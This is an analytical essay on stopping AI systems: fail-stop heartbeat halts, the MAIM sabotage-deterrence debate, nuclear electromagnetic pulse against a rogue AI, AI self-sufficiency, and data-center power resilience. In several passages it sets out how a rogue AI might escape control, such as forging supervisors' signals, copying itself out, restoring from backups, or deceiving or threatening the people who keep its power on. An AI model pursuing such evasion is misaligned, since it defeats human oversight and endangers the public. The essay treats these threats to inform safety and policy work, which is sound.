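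If a halt lasted years or decades, though, drills and paper records would not replace the growth that societies had expected from AI, and any country that cheated would gain a great deal. Barnett and colleagues think people could keep many of the benefits of narrow AI systems, which are built for limited tasks, during a halt. That seems plausible for a program that reads X-rays, but it is less reassuring for a company that has rebuilt its work around general-purpose models.

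### When supervisors lose power or contact

So far, switching off a data center has required someone to give the order. During the Spanish blackout of 2025, someone supervising an AI system from home might have been unable to reach it, and the system could have kept running unsupervised for hours on generator power.

A fail-stop design deals with this by halting the system when its supervision or a required signal is lost. Train brakes have worked this way since the nineteenth century. Air pressure holds them off, so a broken hose stops the train. For an AI system, the supervisors' computers could send a signal every ten seconds, and the chips would halt if three signals in a row failed to arrive. The AI could then run unsupervised for only about 30 seconds.

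Waiting for three missed signals prevents needless stops. If each signal has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting lost, a system that halted after a single loss would stop about nine times a day. Three particular signals in a row would all get lost with a probability of

0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 10<sup>−9</sup>,

and with about 3 million signals a year, that would happen about once in 300 years. In practice, most needless stops would come from network outages, which block every signal at once. Supervisors in two regions, each with their own power, could keep a local outage from stopping the system.

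The best argument for fail-stop is that it removes a rogue AI's incentive to cut the link to its supervisors. If an AI system keeps running when it loses contact, a rogue AI can escape supervision by cutting the link. Under fail-stop, doing so would shut it down, so it would have to forge the supervisors' signal instead. Supervisors can make forgery very difficult by signing each signal with a secret key and including a new random number each time, so that an old recording will not work. The chips would have to check the signature, because a rogue AI might alter ordinary software. Barnett and colleagues rate controls built into chips as low in readiness, so a reliable version of this check does not exist yet.

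Fail-stop also creates a new shared cause of failure. An attacker who jammed the supervisors' signal could stop every site that depended on it, and so could a solar storm that blacked out the supervisors' region. Such stops would be tolerable for training. If the site still has power, the job can save a checkpoint before it halts, and three needless one-hour stops would take up 0.03 percent of a year.

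Stopping an AI system in the middle of a task can be more dangerous than letting it continue. An AI that controls equipment in a chemical plant should hand over to a simpler controller before it halts, and one moving money between accounts should finish or cancel the transfer. A hospital's AI service could keep answering questions for a few hours under local supervision, but without permission to run new code, spend money or contact other systems. The more an AI can do on its own, the stronger the case for halting it when nobody can monitor it.

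A widespread fail-stop could also disturb the grid, as would any sudden halt of chips drawing several gigawatts. Operators could avoid this by cutting off the models' output immediately and having the chips run meaningless calculations while the sites reduced their power use over several minutes.

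## Leaving data centers open to sabotage as a deterrent

The switches described so far belong to a site's owner or its own government. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) argue that rival governments will also find ways to stop an AI project that frightens them, and that this could keep the peace. Under this arrangement, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), countries refrain from racing for dominant AI because they expect their rivals to disable any such attempt. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

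### Steps of the argument

The argument starts from artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. If only one country had it, that country might invent weapons its rivals couldn't counter, or lose control of the system and endanger them as well as itself. Promises wouldn't ease the rivals' fears. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, doubt that Russia would feel reassured by an American pledge to use superintelligence only peacefully.

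The rivals would therefore rather disable the project than wait, and at present they could. The most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is weak, and the chips depend on a fragile supply chain. A government that understood this would have much less reason to race.

Without such a threat, countries may race even if they would prefer not to. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses a simple game to show how two countries can each lose out by slowing down alone, even though both would gain by slowing down together.

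Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, splits the argument into three claims and puts odds on them, with China making the threats. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence (70 percent). If so, China acts, and delays American AI by at least six months (60 percent). If both hold, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 percent). Together that gives

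0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25,

or a one in four chance that events follow the theory. The same odds imply a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China acts and the United States does not back down. These are one researcher's guesses, but they make the dangerous failure about two-thirds as likely as the success.

### The conditions

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to threaten each other's AI projects regardless of what anyone recommends. They intend their proposals to make those threats less likely to start a war.

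- Governments would agree on an escalation ladder, a known sequence of increasingly severe steps, so that a rival could recognize minor interference as a warning.
- Companies would build large AI data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people.
- Inspections and other transparency measures would let rivals tell a dangerous project from a site that merely runs a chatbot.
- Countries would agree not to fortify their sites. They might eventually share off-switches, which would be a form of agreed shutdown.

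Not all of today's large AI sites would qualify. Colossus 2, the largest, is in Memphis.

### Why the sites have to stay vulnerable

Suppose a country gains *G* if its project succeeds and loses *C* if its rivals wreck it, both measured against holding back. If *p* is the chance that the project succeeds despite the rivals, racing pays on average when

*pG* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/(*G* + *C*).

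If the prize is ten times as large as the loss, racing is worth the risk once *p* exceeds 1/11, or about 9 percent. The rivals then need at least a 91 percent chance of stopping the project to deter racing. If the prize is a hundred times as large as the loss, they need 99 percent.

A modest amount of protection can be enough to make deterrence fail. If hardening the sites or dispersing the training raises *p* from 5 percent to 20 percent, the rivals would still succeed four times out of five, but with a prize worth ten times the loss, they would no longer deter anyone.

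This is why Hendrycks and Khoja want countries to avoid hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, who defends the idea, suggests that states might deliberately keep their computing centralized and unhardened, and might threaten any project to build a large underground data center. The construction period would be especially dangerous, because the rival would know that its chance to act was running out.

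Delaney's policy advice depends on which outcome the reader prefers. People who want MAIM should favor remote sites and oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what a project is doing. People who would rather see the United States race should harden data centers and invest in distributed training. Opposing the highest level of cybersecurity seems to me the worst part of this advice, because gaps that let in a rival's spies could also let in criminals or let a rogue AI copy itself out.

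### Whom the threat restrains

MAIM deters political leaders, who can weigh the consequences, and reaches AI companies through them. The link between leaders and companies is weak in the United States, where private firms make many of the key decisions. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis suggests that a government might let its companies continue because it fears losing the lead if it interferes.

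The threat of sabotage restrains AI systems only indirectly. Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and design their own successors. If fear of sabotage kept governments from allowing that, a rogue AI would be less likely to emerge. Once one had emerged, threatening its government would achieve little, because the government could no longer control it. Sabotaging its data centers would leave any copies elsewhere intact.

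### Would rivals see the danger in time?

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that countries can observe their rivals' AI progress well enough for deterrence to work. His essay, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Spies can count chips and watch data centers go up, but progress also comes from better algorithms, which are much harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors.

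Arnold describes two ways a country could misjudge a rival's AI progress. It could miss a breakthrough and let the rival win, or it could see the rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake this for a threat, and attack. False alarms are a problem for any off switch, but here one could lead a country to attack another.

It is also unclear what should trigger sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney warn of "salami slicing", in which a country advances in steps too small to justify a response. Abecassis adds that the plan is circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to win inspections, but a rival needs inspections to tell when to carry it out.

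Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. They note that the United States has never specified exactly which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and that no rival seems willing to test the threshold.

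The comparison is weaker than it looks. If a cyberattack blacked out the country, everyone would know, and only the response would be uncertain. But with AI, rivals may not know whether anything has happened, because a data center doing automated research can look much the same from outside as one serving customers.

Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large amounts of computing in data centers. Outsiders can observe both, so this would largely solve the visibility problem, but it would also hold back a lot of useful AI.

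### Would the damage last?

Wildeford and Delaney note that owners can rebuild a data center and developers can move their training to another one. They add that what researchers have learned about algorithms would survive an attack, since that work isn't tied to a particular building. Abecassis points out that developers who discover tampering can go back to an earlier saved copy of the model. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis describes, sabotage by both sides slowed AI development but never halted it.

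There are also many sites. Mazarr of RAND, a nonprofit that studies security policy, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The five largest AI sites hold less than a third of the capacity that Epoch AI tracks, so a country that lost all five would still have a lot of computing left.

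Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful without stopping a project permanently. That is reasonable if the leader's advantage is small. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025, so a year's delay would have more than erased the American lead. Repairs could easily take a year if they required new large transformers, because there is a queue for them. But the delay would be much shorter if the developer could move its work to other sites.

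*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), RAND's first response to the proposal, raised an objection I find harder to answer. A country that gives up its AI program loses about as much as one whose program a rival destroys. This makes *C* in the formula above very small, so even a slight chance of success would justify racing.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threats would still push a determined country toward less risky methods, and that protecting its project would use up money it could have spent on research. Both effects would be worth having, but this is a large concession, because slowing a race is a much weaker result than preventing one. They themselves don't believe a country would race at all costs if it expected steadily harsher responses. In that case, the main deterrent is fear of what would come after the sabotage.

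### Escalation

Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm that outweighs the action's benefits. Sabotaging an AI project is a form of denial. If sabotage can't reliably stop the project, Abecassis expects countries to turn to punishment, such as attacks on targets that have nothing to do with AI, and punishment is more likely to escalate.

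The victim might also retaliate with much greater force. Wildeford and Delaney cite the US nuclear policy of 2018, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide that American dominance was a smaller risk than such retaliation, in which case their threat of sabotage would not be credible. The RAND critique warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

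Hendrycks and Khoja think the critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. They argue that frightened countries would consider sabotage anyway, and that an agreed escalation ladder would at least give them smaller steps to try first. That supports having a ladder, but it doesn't justify keeping data centers exposed, which makes an early attack more tempting.

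Mazarr also argues that nuclear deterrence was fairly stable in the Cold War because each side's weapons could survive a first strike, so neither side gained by attacking first. MAIM instead relies on first strikes that work. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that their scheme is preemption rather than retaliation, and they compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear program. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, so its case is weak evidence of what China or the United States would do.

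### RAND's alternatives

RAND's later work leans toward protecting AI projects. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller sets out three ways to avert attacks on the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most tasks at least as well as people. A country can protect its projects by hardening or hiding them, threaten to retaliate, or make peace more attractive to rivals, for example by sharing technology. Retaliation is difficult after a covert attack because the victim may not know whom to blame.

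James Fearon, in the same collection, questions the fear behind MAIM. He thinks AGI is unlikely to let a country destroy all of a well-prepared opponent's nuclear weapons at once, because the opponent can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its control systems off networks. If he is right, nuclear-armed countries have less reason to sabotage a rival's AI. They might still do so if their leaders believed AGI could disarm them, which is why Mueller emphasizes perceptions so much.

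Mazarr's own proposal, "Resilient Equilibrium", combines pledges not to attack AI projects with efforts to hide, disperse and harden those projects. It assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so there is no single moment when an attack seems necessary.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also takes the Cold War as its starting point. It proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race to AGI or slow it down. A rival would have less reason to attack American data centers if it expected the attack to achieve little.

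Which approach is better depends mostly on how suddenly AI improves. If progress is gradual and the countries that are behind can catch up, Rideout removes a reason for war at a fairly low risk. If recursive self-improvement could give one country an overwhelming lead within months, resilient American data centers would not calm China and could well alarm it. Hardening would also protect the machines running a rogue AI, so Rideout would need a reliable way to shut them down.

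### What the Gulf strikes add

Iran's drone strikes on several Amazon data centers in the Gulf in March 2026 showed that a state without nuclear weapons can disable large commercial data centers for months. They also weakened one objection to MAIM, Wildeford and Delaney's earlier claim that governments saw launching missiles at data centers as unacceptable.

The strikes are not evidence that the threat of sabotage deters anyone. Iran was fighting a war, not trying to stop an AI project, and no developer is known to have abandoned a project in response. The strikes are also weak evidence of how a nuclear power would react to an attack on data centers in its own territory.

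Other evidence from the Gulf counts against the proposal. Amazon says most customers moved their work elsewhere. Banks and payment services had outages, the kind of civilian harm that remote sites dedicated to AI would be meant to avoid. The Emirates may now put data centers underground. If other governments do the same, each attack will make the next one less likely to work, which will weaken the deterrent.

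## Electromagnetic pulse as a last resort against a rogue AI

Drones and hackers can disable a data center whose location is known, but they are of little use against a rogue AI with copies all over the world. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines three options the United States might try in that case: exploding nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, shutting down the global internet, or releasing AI programs that hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing power.

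Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, chose these options because each might have global reach and the United States might be able to carry it out quickly and alone. The paper considers only an extreme emergency in which the AI has spread worldwide, or soon will, and threatens both the US government and human well-being on a vast scale. Vermeer told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities". After analyzing the electromagnetic pulse option, Vermeer concludes that it may not be viable at all.

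### A fast pulse and a slow one

Gamma rays from a nuclear explosion in space knock electrons loose in the air 20 to 40 kilometers above the ground. Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, and they give off an intense burst of radio waves that lasts about a microsecond. Engineers call this fast part of the pulse E1. The explosion also disturbs Earth's magnetic field for the next few minutes, which induces a geoelectric field in the ground much as a solar storm does. This slow part is E3. (E2, which comes between them, resembles lightning and matters less.)

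Most of the figures below come from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which the electricity industry funds. The sources are EPRI's *Differences Between GMD and HEMP E3* (2019) and Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report*.

| | Fast part | Slow part | Solar storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field at the worst location | 50,000 volts per meter | tens of volts per kilometer | under 10 volts per kilometer |
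| Duration | about a microsecond | under 5 minutes | days |
| Direct damage to electronics | possible | none | none |

The limit of 10 volts per kilometer for solar storms is too low for a few places, since US Geological Survey estimates for parts of Virginia exceed it.

The fast field, at 50,000 volts per meter, can put 500 volts across a piece of metal one centimeter long, which may be enough to destroy a small component and ruin a device even if it isn't connected to any grid. A slow field of 20 volts per kilometer would put only 0.0002 volts across the same piece, but it endangers the grid because the voltage adds up over long lines. Along a 200-kilometer power line it reaches 4,000 volts, which drives 1,000 amperes if the line and its transformers have a total resistance of 4 ohms. That is ten times the current in the earlier solar storm example.

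*Comparison of SS-GIC and MHD-EMP-GIC effects on power systems* finds that solar storms affect a grid more than the slow part of the pulse does, even though the pulse's field is stronger, because the storms last much longer and a transformer's core takes time to saturate. When EPRI modeled the slow part alone, some of the explosions caused a voltage collapse across several states or more, but none blacked out the whole country. EPRI also expected little damage to large transformers. It thought recovery would take about as long as after other big blackouts if utilities had protected their equipment against the fast part.

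Others think this is too mild. The EMP Commission (2020), which Congress first set up in 2001, argues from Soviet test data that EPRI's estimates of the slow field are at least three times too low. OTH Journal's *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019) presents further objections from a task force of military, academic and industry experts. EPRI's members would have to pay for stricter protection, which is a reason to read its results with some care. However, the Commission relies on tests more than sixty years old, and USGS's *Down to Earth* points out that local rock can change the slow field a great deal.

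The best-known test, Starfish Prime, took place in July 1962 about 900 miles from Hawaii. Space Weather Archive's *Nuclear Bombs Can Cause Geomagnetic Storms* (2021) describes auroras from Hawaii to New Zealand, and streetlights going out and burglar alarms sounding in Honolulu. The damage in Hawaii was minor. Soviet tests over Kazakhstan were reportedly more destructive, damaging communications and power equipment.

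Vermeer relies heavily on *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and Its Impact* (2010), in which Savage, Gilbert and Radasky warn against taking comfort from the limited damage in Hawaii in 1962. The explosion was far away, a small island has no long power lines, and people then owned far fewer electronic devices, none as sensitive as today's. But Savage and his colleagues also find it hard to believe that a pulse would end the world as we know it. Nobody has ever exploded a nuclear weapon above modern infrastructure, so nobody knows what the pulse would do to it.

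### How much would reach the chips

Buildings weaken the fast pulse. Engineers measure the reduction in decibels, defined as

20 log<sub>10</sub>(*E*<sub>outside</sub> / *E*<sub>inside</sub>),

where *E* is the field strength. Vermeer cites a figure of 20 decibels for a building with metal siding and no windows, which means the field inside is a tenth as strong. The 500 volts across a centimeter of metal would drop to 50. Masonry and concrete provide less shielding, though still a significant amount. Large data centers often have metal walls and few windows, so the pulse could easily do less damage to the AI's chips than to electronics in ordinary homes.

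Cables can carry the pulse past this shielding. According to Transformer Technology's *EPRI Report Reveals Existing Tech Would Protect U.S. Grid Against Electromagnetic Pulses*, the grid's digital relays generally withstood direct exposure in laboratory tests but were vulnerable to surges from the cables attached to them. A data center's power cables would carry such a surge, though its glass fiber links would not. The surge might damage the cooling controls or the uninterruptible power supply and stop the site even if its chips were unharmed.

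Savage and colleagues add that equipment is easier to damage while it is running, because the pulse can make a machine's own power flow where it shouldn't. Spare servers in a warehouse would be more likely to survive than running ones. An unplugged drive holding a copy of the model would probably survive too, since small objects with no cables pick up very little of the pulse. So even an attack that wrecked every computer running a rogue AI might leave copies from which it could restart.

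In *voyantvoid's Shortform*, a forum user wondered whether attaching long cables to AI chips would make them easier to destroy with an electromagnetic pulse. It might, if the chips' owners cooperated. But anyone helping the AI could unplug the cables, and the pulse would still do just as much harm to hospitals.

Distance also weakens the pulse. By Vermeer's estimate, one explosion could affect more than a million square kilometers, but the field would exceed 75 percent of its peak over only about 100,000, roughly the area of Kentucky. The contiguous United States covers about 8 million square kilometers, so it would take

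8,000,000 / 100,000 = 80

explosions to cover it with strong fields. Vermeer gives a range of 50 to 100. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The explosions could not all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one, and nobody knows how long.

### Four assumptions

Vermeer argues that the pulse would be a viable option only if four things were true:

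1. Fields near peak strength would damage or disrupt enough of the electronics that the AI needs. Only a real attack could settle this.
2. The United States would have enough suitable weapons and the means to deliver them.
3. The attack would do more harm to the AI's pursuit of its goals than to people's efforts to survive.
4. Nuclear-armed countries would not respond with a massive attack of their own.

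If officials know which data centers the AI is using, a few explosions might be enough. But they can then cut the power to those sites instead, as Vermeer points out, with far less damage and risk of war. The pulse has an advantage only when the AI could be almost anywhere, which is also when an attack would take the most weapons.

The fourth assumption is very doubtful. To Russia or China, an American pulse attack would look like the start of a nuclear war, because disabling an opponent's communications is an obvious first step. Vermeer thinks the United States would have to communicate its intentions credibly beforehand. That would be difficult in a crisis, especially if the AI could forge messages or had taken over the networks that carried them.

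A government would also have to be sure of its explanation to get other countries to believe it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises in which officials, former officials and analysts played the US president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and at first nobody knew who was behind it. If China was responsible, the players wanted to prepare for conflict in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. They saw these responses as incompatible. A nuclear pulse over China would destroy any chance of getting that help, and a mistake about the attacker could start a needless war.

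The players mostly wanted more precise tools, such as ways to shut down particular systems without shutting down everything, along with secure communications and backups that would survive the crisis. Many also said an effective response might be nearly impossible once an AI had spread as far as it had in the scenario. That difficulty makes desperate measures more tempting but no more likely to work.

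### Would people recover before the AI?

If the pulse works and no country retaliates, the third assumption depends on whether people or the AI would recover faster. People would be in serious trouble. EPRI has mainly studied high-voltage transmission, but its researcher Randy Horton says in EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them* that a real pulse "would hit everything". CSIS's *High-Altitude Nuclear Explosions* lists power plants, cell towers and satellites among the things at risk, and the people trying to find the AI would need most of them.

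Unlike an AI, people can think and do repairs without electricity, at least while they have food and water, which gives them a large advantage. If the pulse caused a long blackout, most of the AI's surviving chips would stop once their generators ran out of diesel.

Broken hardware would take much longer to stop it. Salpekar and colleagues' figures for a Meta training job imply about 1.8 hardware interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. If every interruption put a server permanently out of action and nobody repaired any, the share still working after *t* days would be

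exp(−0.0018*t*),

or about 95 percent after a month and 52 percent after a year. Even this is pessimistic, since a restart clears some faults. The figures are for normal conditions, so servers that a pulse had weakened might fail sooner. Still, a rogue AI that kept its electricity and cooling could probably run for months without a repair crew. Its most urgent need would be for people who run power plants, deliver fuel and mend power lines.

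How long AI will keep needing those people is disputed. Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human had died. Such a population would need robots to maintain the power plants and buildings, and eventually to mine quartz, make chips and build more data centers. In January 2026, Cotra thought self-sufficiency was more likely than not within ten years and possible within five.

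The journalist Timothy B. Lee disagrees in his debate with Cotra, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* He puts the chance of this happening within 20 years below 10 percent, and his median estimate is 50 years. He argues that robots still lack anything like a human hand, and that a robot that breaks down every week is useless if fixing it is expensive. He also thinks that much of what chip factory workers know isn't written down. If they all disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks intact.

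Cotra replies that software holds robots back more than their bodies do, and software is improving quickly. Companies also have a strong financial reason to train AI on the unwritten knowledge in chip factories, because they can't get enough chips. A very capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error, or might skip robots by inventing tiny machines that copy themselves.

I find Cotra's case fairly convincing for work inside factories, where the money is. Lee's is better for the scattered repair jobs that a pulse would create. Those jobs involve climbing poles and crawling under floors, and a robot that does 99 percent of a job still needs a person nearby for the rest. A pulse would also break many robots, factories and power lines at the same time, so an AI population that could barely maintain itself in an ordinary year might well fail to rebuild.

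AI still depends heavily on people. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain the AI systems now running, and Lee agrees. Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, also predicts that AI will automate AI research before it automates the production of chips and electricity. There could then be a few years in which AI is far better than people at research but still can't keep its own power on.

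During those years a nuclear pulse would usually be unnecessary, because grid operators could disconnect the data centers. They would also have to do this after a pulse, before repair crews restored power to the region, or any surviving chips there would get power again too.

Once AI no longer needs people, the pulse is unlikely to be enough. Vermeer's scenario involves such an AI, which can survive and function without human maintainers. It might have shielded robots and could restore itself from backups while people were struggling to get clean water. Vermeer warns that crippling humanity's own computers and power supply in that situation would be extremely counterproductive.

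The pulse makes the most sense in between, when an AI still needs people to run power plants but has deceived or threatened them into doing it. Cotra thinks an AI could plausibly take over the world while it still depended on people, and worries about when it needs only hundreds or thousands of them. A government might then be unable to get anyone to turn off the power. But if so few people were keeping the AI running, officials would do better to find them and the plants where they worked than to black out a continent.

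### Waiting for a solar storm

A severe solar storm could also black out a large region, and no country would mistake it for a nuclear attack. But it would be a poor substitute for a pulse because it would leave the AI's chips and drives undamaged.

It would also have to arrive at the right time. Suppose an 1859-class storm has a 1 percent chance of occurring each year, which is near the top of the plausible range. The chance of one during a given 30-day emergency is

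1 − 0.99<sup>30/365</sup> ≈ 0.0008,

or about 0.08 percent, roughly 1 in 1,200. Severe storms are more common near the peak of the solar cycle, but tripling the odds would still give only about 1 in 400. Counting every storm stronger than that of March 1989, at roughly 23 percent a decade, gives about 1 in 470. To have an even chance of seeing an 1859-class storm, people would have to wait 69 years.

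Nobody could aim the storm either, so it might black out the agency searching for the AI and miss the data center altogether.

A society that left its grid exposed in the hope of such a storm would suffer the damage mostly in ordinary times. If one 30-day emergency occurred in 20 years, a storm during those years would be about 240 times as likely to strike outside the emergency as during it.

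## Building AI computing to survive physical hazards

If accidental outages are a poor way to stop a rogue AI, there is little reason to tolerate the harm they do in ordinary years. Companies and governments already pay to prevent outages. Some methods replace one shared cause of failure with another, and some also make the computing harder to stop on purpose.

### Who needs the machines to keep running

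The UK has classed data centers as critical national infrastructure since September 2024, according to *Data centres*, a briefing for Parliament by Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026). The UK government's *Data centres* argues that patient records, email and financial systems all depend on them. The status itself imposes few duties, but the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require larger sites to manage their risks under the communications regulator, Ofcom. The House of Commons was still considering amendments to the bill on November 24, 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

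Singapore's parliament passed its own law on October 7. *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026) reports that the law will require licenses for data centers whose computing equipment needs at least 10 megawatts and for cloud companies that earn at least S$100 million a year from local users. License holders must have continuity and disaster recovery plans, and the regulator can fine them up to S$1 million or 10 percent of their Singapore turnover. Tan Kiat How, the minister in charge, argued that one failure can spread through the economy because many services often depend on the same data center.

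The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the US government to designate the whole AI sector, including developers and chips, as critical infrastructure (SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026)).

The British and Singaporean rules cover data centers of every kind, so they say little about how much people need AI in particular. What customers pay is a better guide. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, estimate that a gigawatt of chips serving AI models can bring in $100 billion a year, or about $11 million an hour. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells data to investors, and many sites will earn less. Taking the figure at face value, a one-gigawatt site would lose this much:

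| Availability | Outage per year | Lost revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 88 hours | $1 billion |
| 99.9% | 8.8 hours | $100 million |
| 99.99% | 53 minutes | $10 million |

Owners therefore have a strong reason to pay for reliability even if no law requires it. They have much less reason to prevent losses that fall on others, such as a hospital's canceled operations. An owner also has no particular reason to care whether its site fails alone or on the same day as twenty others, although that matters a great deal to a country.

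### Power plants at the data center

Meta's Prometheus campus in New Albany, Ohio, is getting two 200-megawatt gas-fired plants, together called Socrates. According to Cleanview's *Meta New Albany (Socrates)*, the pipeline company Williams is building them and aimed to finish in the third quarter of 2026. The Ohio Power Siting Board says the northern plant "will not be physically connected to the electric power grid".

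Williams first expected to spend about $1.6 billion, including pipelines (MarketBeat, *Williams Companies Q1 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025). A later report, *Williams Eyes Upstream Gas Purchase to Power $5.1B AI Data Center Platform*, puts the cost at $2 billion for 440 megawatts. That is about $4.5 billion per gigawatt, close to the $5 billion Holbrook and colleagues consider typical. A site would earn that back in 20 days at their revenue estimate and a 90 percent margin.

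Each plant has 30 turbines and engines that can produce up to a combined 258 megawatts. It could lose two of the largest, at about 22 megawatts each, and still supply its full 200 megawatts. Because it has no grid connection or long power lines, it is largely safe from grid collapses and solar storms. Floods and missiles would be as dangerous as before. Heat would be a slightly worse problem, because gas turbines produce less power in hot air, when cooling needs more.

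A plant without a grid also has to steady its own supply. On a large grid, thousands of spinning generators absorb a sudden change in demand. When xAI ran its first Colossus site on gas turbines, the chips' demand jumped by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second. Such swings wear out turbine shafts, and the company installed 150 megawatts of batteries to smooth them. Holbrook and colleagues have seen projects plan for 99 or 99.9 percent availability while off the grid, and for 99.9 or 99.99 percent once they connect.

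So an off-grid site may well be less reliable than one that uses the grid as a backup. Companies build off-grid sites mainly because a grid connection takes years. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reported in March that data centers worldwide had 2 gigawatts of on-site gas power running and about 114 gigawatts planned. Developers will probably abandon many of those plans, but Holbrook and colleagues count 75 gigawatts of binding equipment orders.

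All these plants need gas, which becomes a new shared cause. Socrates gets its supply through a single branch line of about 20 miles, which connects to two interstate pipelines, according to S&P Global. Suppose each interstate pipeline has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year and the branch line has a 0.1 percent chance. The chance of losing the gas is then about

(0.01 × 0.01) + 0.001 = 0.0011,

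and the branch line accounts for nine-tenths of it. The second pipeline helps a lot, but a third would be nearly useless.

The sum is also correct only if the two pipelines fail independently, which is doubtful in a cold snap that freezes the wells feeding both. In Texas in February 2021, frozen gas equipment shut down power plants, and the resulting power cuts shut down more gas equipment. Robb (2026), the head of NERC, told Congress in *Testimony of James B. Robb* that the gas system performed significantly better in Winter Storm Fern in January 2026 than in earlier storms, although production fell. He added that the storm was less cold than forecast and that a larger, longer one could have had a very different outcome.

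Protection against freezing is still voluntary for most of North America's gas equipment, according to SAN's *Data centers drive ‘elevated risk’ of electricity shortages this winter*. NERC has warned of pipeline limits this winter in parts of the Midwest, the Southeast and New England, Walton (2026) reports in *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements*. New pipelines may also serve several sites. Williams expects the one it is building for Meta's data center in Eagle Mountain, Utah, to carry gas for other customers later (S&P Global). If a company took ten data centers off one grid, they could still all depend on the same gas field.

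On-site generation also removes the grid operator's ability to disconnect the site. Skinner explains in *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter* that grid operators can again seek emergency orders this winter to put large customers on backup generators. Such an order would not affect a site like Socrates, which draws no power from the grid.

Someone can still close a valve on the gas line, and this might work faster than cutting off a site with diesel tanks. Suppose the 20-mile branch line is 16 inches wide. It holds about 4,000 cubic meters, which at 60 times atmospheric pressure amounts to 240,000 cubic meters of ordinary gas. At 3.5 kilowatt-hours of electricity per cubic meter, that is

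240,000 × 3.5 = 840,000 kilowatt-hours,

or about two hours of running for a 400-megawatt plant. In practice the turbines would stop sooner, because they need a minimum pressure, though batteries could keep some chips going a little longer. A data center on diesel can run for a day or two. But Holbrook and colleagues note that some sites may need stored liquefied gas or a second fuel to survive a pipeline failure, and an owner who adds either makes the valve much less useful.

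Governments have more control before a plant opens. New Mexico blocked a pipeline intended for one of OpenAI's Stargate sites, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. The pipeline company now hopes to start service in February 2027, and the state's supreme court has paused the site's air permit. Powers like these can delay a project for months, but they are far too slow for an emergency. The UK, by contrast, is allowing its most favored projects to use their own gas turbines while they wait for a grid connection, Clark and colleagues report.

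### Training across several sites

Google has trained a model across several data centers, and Microsoft is linking its Fairwater sites in Georgia and Wisconsin with its own fiber network. Microsoft has committed more than $7 billion to the Wisconsin site, but neither company has separately disclosed the cost of spreading a training run across several sites.

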